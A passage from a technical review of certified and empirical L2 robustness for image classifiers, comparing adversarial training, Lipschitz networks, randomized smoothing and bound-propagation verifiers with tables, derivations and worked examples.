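| Motion blur | 79.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 82.2 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 85.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 90.8 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
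| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 91.2 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 66.3 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 78.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 85.0 |

An L2 budget of 0.1 improves accuracy on every type of blur, but by only three to six points for all except glass blur. It does not help with lighting changes. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at 0.01, the smallest budget tested, and keeps falling as the budget grows.

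The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is a poor choice for blur too. Training at 0.5 leaves accuracy on defocus blur unchanged and raises it by one point on motion blur, but lowers it by 27 points on fog and 26 on contrast. A budget of 0.1 is best for blur, but Kireev and colleagues note that worst-case robustness extends little beyond the training budget. Training at 0.1 is therefore not enough for worst-case robustness at 0.5, or for the guarantees usually sought in verification.

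### L2 against per-pixel training

When Kireev and colleagues chose the best budget for each norm, L2 training did slightly better than per-pixel training. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83.4% for L2 and 82.7% for per-pixel training, and the gap was also 0.7 points with a larger network. On the corrupted versions of ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet, the averages were 48.4% for L2, 47.7% for per-pixel and 47.5% for ordinary training.

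The gap is wider at the usual budgets, where training with an L2 budget of 0.5 gave 79.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and training with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%. But that per-pixel limit allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, and L2 training with a budget of 1 did no better, at 73.7%. The size of the allowed changes may matter more than which norm limits them. Kireev and colleagues report plain per-pixel training only as averages over the corruptions, so their results don't show whether L2 training has any particular advantage for blur or lighting.

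### Larger pictures and newer networks

On ImageNet-100, L2 training raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one percentage point overall, and the gain came from the stronger corruptions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest severity but fell from 70.9% to 70.1% at the lowest. The L2 budgets tried on this dataset were at most 0.2.

Earlier results on ImageNet-C were more negative. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that per-pixel adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used existing robust networks without adjusting the perturbation limit used in training.

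Ford and colleagues found that the published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, so compression adds a second corruption to each. One of their networks, trained with random noise, correctly classified 57% of pictures when they added the strongest Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% of the published files with the same noise.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that accept images on image captioning and visual question answering. Models with image encoders trained using AdvXL, a large-scale adversarial training method, did better than other robust models on every type of corruption. Because this comparison was among robust models, it doesn't show whether they handle corruption better than ordinary models.

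*From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared adversarial with ordinary training on traffic signs. Models trained either way did well on clear pictures but fell below 70% accuracy in the heaviest simulated snow. Kireev and colleagues' figures for a small 2021 network may not hold for current models, but these results give no reason to expect L2 robustness to keep models accurate in bad weather.

### Why a small budget helps with large noise

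It may seem odd that training against changes of norm 0.1 should help with noise of norm 5. Ford and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean picture to the boundary is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.5 away from the original, more than 20 times as far, but nearly all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary. Only the part that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and its standard deviation is just 0.1. Doubling d would cut the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly follow this relationship.

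The argument doesn't carry over to lighting. A brightness shift moves all pixel values in the same direction, so the individual changes don't cancel out as they do in random noise. If the shift points towards the decision boundary, a large share of its norm may move the image towards that boundary, and moving the boundary 0.1 further away helps little against a shift of norm 5.

### The frequency explanation

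Yin and colleagues explain why training on perturbed images helps with some corruptions and hurts with others by the frequencies a network relies on. Photographs have little energy in fine detail (high frequencies), so a small perturbation can obscure the detail while barely affecting the broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies). A network trained on perturbed images learns to ignore high frequencies and depend on low ones. This makes it more accurate when noise or blur damages the detail, but less accurate when fog or a contrast change alters the low frequencies.

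One experiment added filtered noise with an L2 norm of 8 to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either an adversarially trained network or one trained on Gaussian noise. When the noise contained only high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

They also trained a network on images passed through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. This forces the network to use low frequencies without any adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Filtering alone therefore reproduces the pattern of gains and losses seen with adversarial training, which is good evidence that frequency explains much of that pattern.

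The frequency explanation starts to fail with lighting. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog, which should have helped if fog's low frequencies were the problem. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of what it needs.

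Brightness doesn't fit the explanation well either. A uniform shift has the lowest possible frequency, so the explanation would predict a large loss, but at an L2 budget of 0.1, Kireev and colleagues' network loses only 1.3 points on brightness, compared with 11 on fog and 13 on contrast. Distance doesn't explain the gap between brightness and fog, since the two changes have similar L2 norms.

Loss of contrast may be the better explanation. Fog and contrast changes both shrink the differences between neighbouring areas, so a network trained to be insensitive to small differences may miss the ones it needs. A brightness shift preserves the differences between areas until pixel values reach black or white. Loss of contrast would also explain why training on fog-like noise failed, because adding noise doesn't reduce the contrast of the underlying image.

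### Does the L2 limit itself matter?

Training on random noise is a good comparison for L2 training because it has no perturbation limit and no search for a worst case. Kireev and colleagues' noise-trained network has a higher average accuracy than their L2-trained one, 85.0% against 83.4%, but three of the 15 corruptions are themselves noise. On the other 12, the two methods are practically equal, at 83.9% for random noise and 83.8% for L2 training, while ordinary training averages 80.1%.

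L2 training is harder to get wrong than training with added noise. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every training picture instead of half of them, the network became tuned to that level of noise, and its accuracy on defocus blur fell to 78.8%, below the ordinary network's. L2 training didn't have this problem.

More varied changes to the training pictures work better than either. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. It improved on ordinary training for both blur and lighting, reaching 92.3% on defocus blur, 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 96.4% on brightness. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, averaged 86.6% in Kireev and colleagues' tests. Adding L2 training raised that to 88.3%, but added only 0.4 points when AugMix also included a term that rewards consistent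 predictions.

Certified radii follow the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues rewarded consistent predictions across noisy copies of each picture, the average radius for the lighting and weather group on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.301 to 0.346. Also varying the frequency content of the training pictures and strengthening the consistency reward raised it to 0.384. On ImageNet, the consistency reward produced most of the gain, and the further changes raised the radius only from 0.220 to 0.239.

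Other methods improve robustness without a worst-case L2 search. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* that random noise drawn under a combination of norms improves robustness even on top of strong augmentation. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) directly adjusted a network's sensitivity to different frequencies in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* and improved its accuracy on robustness tests. Most of the gain on blur therefore seems to come from exposing a network to varied changes and making it less dependent on fine detail, and training with an L2 limit is one way to do that.

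Training can also use the blurs and lighting changes themselves. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang applied one of 24 random transformations, including blur, brightness and fog, to each ImageNet training picture. This raised average accuracy from 21.4% to 50.0% when the network was tested on the worst of 50 random settings of each transformation. The network was trained and tested on the same kinds of change, whereas the L2-trained networks were tested on corruptions that were not used in their training.

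## How is an L2 radius certified, and how large can it be?

A certified radius requires a proof, whereas corruption tests measure accuracy on particular altered pictures. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as two leading methods for L2 limits. The layers of a Lipschitz network keep its output from changing faster than a known rate, and a single run of the network yields a certificate that always holds. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it takes thousands of runs and leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

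### From margin to radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin M is the highest score minus the second highest. Write F(x) for the list of scores. If F has Lipschitz constant L, then for any perturbation δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

To change the prediction, δ has to close the gap between the winning score and some rival. Suppose the list of scores moves by a total L2 distance of s. The gap closes fastest if the winner falls by s/√2 and the rival rises by s/√2, which narrows it by √2 · s. A perturbation δ can therefore narrow the gap by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the prediction stays the same as long as this is less than M. The certified radius is

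R = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the certified radius is R = 0.2/1.414 ≈ 0.141, just enough to cover the usual budget of 36/255. A radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.6, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different prediction. As Brau and colleagues explain, the two are equal only if the gap shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary between the classes. Usually it shrinks more slowly, so the true distance is larger than the certified radius.

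### Layers that never stretch a distance

Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but computing it exactly is intractable. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a simple upper bound. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and its constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The usual step between linear layers, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1.

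This bound grows quickly with depth. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 gives a radius of only 0.000007. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. Verifiers for ordinary networks try to use this to tighten the bound, but doing so is difficult.

Lipschitz networks keep the constant of every layer at 1 or below, so their product can't exceed 1. Dividing W by its largest singular value achieves this, but it shrinks distances in most other directions, and this shrinkage builds up over many layers. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. These rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance, so the bound stays tight however many are stacked.

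The difficulty is keeping W orthogonal while training adjusts it. Designers have tried several remedies:

- **Penalty.** The training program adds a cost for any difference between WᵀW and I. This pulls W towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- **Construction.** The program trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes an orthogonal matrix from it. BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses some directions and leaves the rest alone.
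- **Direct update.** LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, multiplies W at each step by another orthogonal matrix close to I. A fast approximation introduces small errors, which the program removes after each pass through the training pictures.

Convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to handle. BRONet applies its construction separately to each frequency, which requires Fourier transforms and complex numbers. Hu and colleagues avoid convolutions altogether because they prove that a single-channel filter, with the picture wrapping round at its borders, preserves every L2 distance only if it shifts the whole picture, with or without reversing its sign. A blur does not preserve every distance because it weakens fine detail.

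LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) runs orthogonal layers only about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet-scale tasks, so speed is no longer their main drawback. But the restriction rules out some successful designs. Standard attention, the central operation in transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

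### What a small Lipschitz constant costs in accuracy

Useful certificates need large margins as well as a known constant. Training can encourage large margins by subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that class must outscore the others by more than the offset.

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks of similar design with different Lipschitz constants. The table gives percentages of test pictures. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs, with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

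| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| No limit | 93.0 | none | 0.3 |

The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to constant, but the constant still matters because the training loss depends on the absolute size of the scores. With a constant of 1, the scores can't differ by much, so the loss stays high even on easy pictures. Training then keeps widening margins that are already adequate and does worse on harder pictures. A constant of 4 gives better results than 1 in every column. Above 4, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls.

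The network with a constant of 128 is certified on almost no images at an L2 radius of 36/255, yet it withstands attacks on a third of the images at a radius three and a half times as large. Stronger attacks might lower that fraction, but most of the missing certificates are probably due to a loose bound rather than a fragile network.

Networks designed for certification can be less accurate under attack than adversarially trained ones. Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under attack, ten points above the best Lipschitz network in the table. It has no useful Lipschitz bound, so nobody can certify its predictions this way.

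### Deterministic results

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with BRONet and older Lipschitz networks. All figures below are percentages of test images, and all the certificates are deterministic. "Extra data" means the training set also included images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network and parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
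| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | BRONet, 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
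| ImageNet, extra data | BRONet, 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, a large Lipschitz network trained with extra data has nearly matched the clean accuracy of Chiron and colleagues' unrestricted network, which reached 93.0%. The gains shrink as the radius grows. With extra data, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 5.5 points on clean pictures but by only 1.3 at a radius of 108/255. An older network, AOL, certified 49.0% at that radius without extra data, more than LipNeXt did, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

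Model size also matters less on ImageNet than it appears to in the headline comparison. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses extra data. When BRONet uses extra data, it comes within half a point of LipNeXt with about one twenty-third as many parameters.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It classified 41.0% of clean pictures correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified by the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%, so larger networks may still improve the results.

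Perturbations at these radii, if spread evenly across an image, change each value by less than two levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and by less than one on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify a picture x, a program makes many copies and adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. It runs f on all of them and returns the class that f predicts most often. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, an idealised version of this procedure that uses infinitely many copies.

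Let p be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that g predicts the same class for every picture closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. That is an average change of 0.76 levels per value on a 224×224 colour picture and 5.3 levels on a 32×32 one.

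The proof looks for the base classifier that would do worst. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and f may classify the moved copies differently. Among all base classifiers that choose the winning class with probability p before the move, the one whose probability falls furthest has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Measured along δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, and this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the move, the probability of the winning class is

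Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 after a move of 0.5, to 0.63 after a move of 1, and to one half at 1.16. For any other base classifier with the same p, the probability after the same move is at least as high. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary is the same expression with error rate μ = 1 − p. They used it as an approximation for real networks, but here the distance is guaranteed because the flat boundary is the worst case.

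The certified set is an L2 ball because the noise density depends only on the L2 distance from the centre, so the calculation depends on the length of δ but not on which pixels change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger set. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p for which δ changes g's output.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses more noise on some pixels than on others, which stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid. With p unchanged, the pixel with the least noise determines the size of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the ellipsoid.

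Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the picture, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this constant again gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Adding noise therefore provides a known Lipschitz constant, which an ordinary network lacks.

The base classifier has to recognise pictures under noise far larger than the certified perturbations. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224×224 picture has an L2 norm of about 194, which is about 167 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training.

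### How the number of copies caps the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then count how many of 100,000 new copies the network assigns to that class. They calculate a lower confidence bound on p from this count and put it into the formula. The probability α that the true p is below the bound is at most 0.001. If the network assigns 9,900 of 10,000 copies to a class, the bound is about 0.9865. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 1.11, instead of the 1.16 given by using the observed share of 0.99 as p.

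Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. If p were exactly α^(1/n), all n copies would agree with probability α, so a unanimous vote can't justify a bound above that value. The largest possible radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
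| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Beyond 10,000 copies, each tenfold increase raises the cap by little more than half a σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Increasing σ raises the cap with less computation, but it also hides more of the picture, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

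The guarantee is statistical because an unlucky draw of noise can make p look higher than it is. With α = 0.001, at most one certificate in a thousand should be wrong for this reason, on average, regardless of the attacker's skill.

Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. They also argue that lowering it takes many more copies, but cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same cap. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the cap falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depends little on α.

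Running time is a more serious objection. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture. Lin and colleagues still describe 10,000 to 100,000 runs per picture as the usual requirement. They replace the noisy copies with samples from a simple probability distribution fitted to the network's output, which reduces the computation by up to an order of magnitude. But their method treats the network as approximately linear near the picture, and a confidence bound on the samples doesn't cover the error in that approximation. The certificate therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the network itself.

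Predicting a class takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program returned no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the edge of the certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied. The idealised classifier g still gives the right answer there, but a program that uses a limited number of copies may return no answer.

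### Statistical results

The ImageNet figures below come from Cohen and colleagues (2019), who used ResNet-50 as the base classifier. They measured accuracy on 500 test images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points. Clean accuracy is that of the smoothed classifier.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33 |
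| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 0.66 |
| 2 | – | – | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 |

Cohen and colleagues also list σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy for a radius of 2. This can't be right, because the largest radius they can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. The entry probably belongs to σ = 1.

These 2019 smoothing results still beat the newest deterministic ones on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, smoothing certified 37% of pictures, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. At 36/255, smoothing certified at least 49%, because a certificate at 0.5 also covers that smaller radius, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Smoothing also had higher clean accuracy in both cases, but LipNeXt's certificates have no statistical error and take a single run instead of 100,000.

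Later smoothing methods use much stronger base classifiers. A common approach cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, before classifying them. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier. It uses 10,000 copies per certificate and α = 0.001, which limits the radius to 1.60 for σ = 0.5 and 3.20 for σ = 1.

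The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, far above any Lipschitz network. The smoothed version is less accurate because removing heavy noise also removes or invents detail. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, which hurts accuracy especially at larger radii. Training the classifier to handle the resulting errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. That radius corresponds to an average change of 11 levels per value, but MNIST pictures are simple handwritten digits.

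A single σ also can't suit every radius. With low noise, many pictures can be certified at small radii but none at large ones, while high noise lowers accuracy overall. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise level from picture to picture and reports strong results at both small and large radii. The proof assumes the same σ throughout the ball, so such methods need an addition to it.

### What the radius implies for a per-pixel limit

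An L2 certificate of radius R covers a per-pixel limit of only R/√n, because the ball has to contain the corners of the per-pixel box. The network may well be robust throughout a larger box, but R alone is not enough to prove it.

For the example radius of 1.16, the implied limit is 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76/255 on ImageNet. A limit below 1/255 allows no change in an ordinary image file, so on ImageNet the converted certificate covers altered files only if R is at least 1.52. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies, that radius would require σ of at least 1.6, so the noise's standard deviation would be larger than the whole range from black to white.

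Changing the noise to match the box makes matters worse. Hong and colleagues list the radius for uniform noise, where each value's noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −λ and λ:

2λ(1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/n))

The cloud of noisy copies then fills a box. When n is large, shifting the box slightly along all n dimensions at once leaves little overlap with the original, so how f classifies one set of copies is weak evidence of how it classifies the other. At p = 0.99 on ImageNet, this per-pixel radius is about 390 times smaller than the one converted from Gaussian smoothing with the same standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues report that converting L2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing can give state-of-the-art certified per-pixel robustness, despite the √n factor.

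For a uniform brightness shift, the conversion to a per-pixel limit loses nothing, because the shift points directly toward a corner of the box. On a 224×224 picture, an L2 radius of 1.16 and the per-pixel limit derived from it both cover shifts of up to 0.76 levels.

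## Why do verifiers built for per-pixel limits struggle with L2 limits?

Lipschitz networks need special layers, and randomized smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input instead of the network itself. A third group of tools takes an ordinary trained network and tries to prove directly that its prediction can't change. Many of the leading ones use bound propagation, which computes linear bounds layer by layer and works best under per-pixel limits.

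*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the annual competition for these tools. The rules describe robustness over a "hyper-box", in which each input value has its own lower and upper limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with a search over cases. Four of the other six ranked tools track sets with flat faces (zonotopes or star sets), which can only approximate the ball defined by an L2 limit.

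Under an L2 limit, bound propagation can do worse than the much cruder method of multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. Chiu and colleagues tested α-CROWN, the bound-propagation part of the winning tool, on ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters. At an L2 radius of 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of 200 pictures. The cruder method certified 47.5%, and computing the product took about a second.

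### Bound propagation step by step

Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and may add a constant, producing values called preactivations. The layer then applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. To certify a picture, the verifier minimizes the correct class's score minus a rival's score over the allowed set. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, the prediction can't change within that set. With ten classes, this takes nine minimizations per picture.

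Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so bound propagation computes a value that the minimum can't fall below:

1. Find an interval from l to u that contains each preactivation z for every allowed picture.
2. Put straight lines above and below each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. Otherwise the neuron is "unstable", and the lines are αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
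3. Work backwards from the difference in scores. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative, then multiply by the layer's weights. Repeating this down to the input gives a linear lower bound g·x + h, with slope g and offset h.
4. Minimise g·x + h over the allowed set. For an L2 ball of radius ε around x̂, the minimum is g·x̂ + h − ε‖g‖₂. For a per-pixel limit of ε, it is g·x̂ + h − ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g.

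α-CROWN adjusts every α to raise the final bound. The intervals for deeper layers come from the same procedure, with each preactivation in turn treated as the output.

Chiu and colleagues work through a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may lie anywhere in a disc of radius 1 around the point (1, 1). Its first layer swaps the inputs, and its second computes the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The output is

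−ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs stay between 0 and 2, so the first layer's ReLUs change nothing. Interval arithmetic puts each difference between −2 and 2, where the linear upper bound is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper bounds cancels the slopes and leaves 2, so the output is at least −2.

The output equals −|x₁ − x₂|. In the square around the disc, it reaches −2 only at the corners (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are √2 away from the centre. Inside the disc, the lowest output is −√2 ≈ −1.41.

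Tighter intervals would close the gap in this example. Step 4 shows that x₁ − x₂ can't exceed √2 inside the disc, and using that interval in step 2 gives the exact answer, −√2. With more neurons, even the tightest possible intervals may not give the exact answer.

### Where the ball turns into a box

The lines in step 2 have to hold over each neuron's whole interval, whatever values the other neurons take. Together, the intervals of n neurons form an n-dimensional box. If the preactivations lie in a ball of radius ρ, the corners of the smallest box containing it are √n · ρ from the centre. The lines therefore allow for combinations of preactivations that no permitted picture can produce.

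The size of the loss is easy to calculate for a single layer of 100 ReLUs. Take

F(x) = −Σ ReLU(xᵢ)

over all x with ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1. Negative values use up the L2 budget without lowering F, so the minimum has none. For values that are zero or above, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σxᵢ ≤ √100 · ‖x‖₂ ≤ 10. Setting every xᵢ to 0.1 reaches this limit, so the true minimum is −10.

Bound propagation starts from the interval −1 to 1 for each xᵢ. This interval is as narrow as possible, because any single value can reach either end. The upper line is ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ xᵢ/2 + 1/2, and adding up 100 of them gives

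F(x) ≥ −½ Σxᵢ − 50

Inside the ball, −½ Σxᵢ is at least −5, so the final bound is −55.

Almost all of the error is in the offset of −50. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2,

F(x) = −½ Σxᵢ − ½ Σ|xᵢ|

Bound propagation allows every |xᵢ| to be 1 at the same time, which makes their sum 100. That happens only at the corners of the box, which are 10 from the centre. Inside the ball, Σ|xᵢ| is at most 10, so an offset of −5 would be enough. The offset from bound propagation is too large in magnitude by a factor of 10, which is √n, and the whole bound is too low by a factor of 5.5.

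The gap between the true minimum and the standard bound grows with the number of values. With 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, the true minimum is −55 and the standard bound is −1,564.

Under a per-pixel limit of 1, the same lines give an exact bound, because all 100 values can be 1 at once. The true minimum is −100, and step 4 also gives −100.

### Splitting into cases

Stronger verifiers add branch and bound. They split an unstable neuron into two cases, one with a positive preactivation and one with a negative preactivation. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the neuron no longer causes error. The verifier computes a bound for each case and splits again if necessary.

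Splitting ReLUs into cases is slow when many neurons each contribute a small error. Splitting ten of the 100 ReLUs produces 1,024 cases. In the worst case, where all ten values are positive, the bound is −√(10 + 90/4) − 45 ≈ −50.7. Splitting 50 produces about 10¹⁵ cases, and the worst bound is still −32.9.

On ConvLarge, β-CROWN, which adds this search to α-CROWN, certified 5% of the pictures when allowed 300 seconds for each. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which add further constraints called cutting planes, certified 6%, even though Chiu and colleagues had put the L2 limit into the part of each program that searches for the cutting planes.

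### Why semidefinite relaxations do better

A semidefinite relaxation can use the fact that the squared changes share one budget. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by rewriting y = ReLU(z) as three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

The third condition makes y equal to either 0 or z, and the first two select the larger. The third condition contains the products y² and yz. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities and collects these variables in a matrix P. The ReLU conditions are then linear in the entries of P. The L2 limit is also linear in these entries, because it is a sum of squares.

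P should equal vvᵀ, where v is the vector containing 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs. Enforcing this exactly would be as hard as the original problem, so the relaxation only requires P to be positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u. The square of any entry of P is therefore at most the product of the diagonal entries in its row and column.

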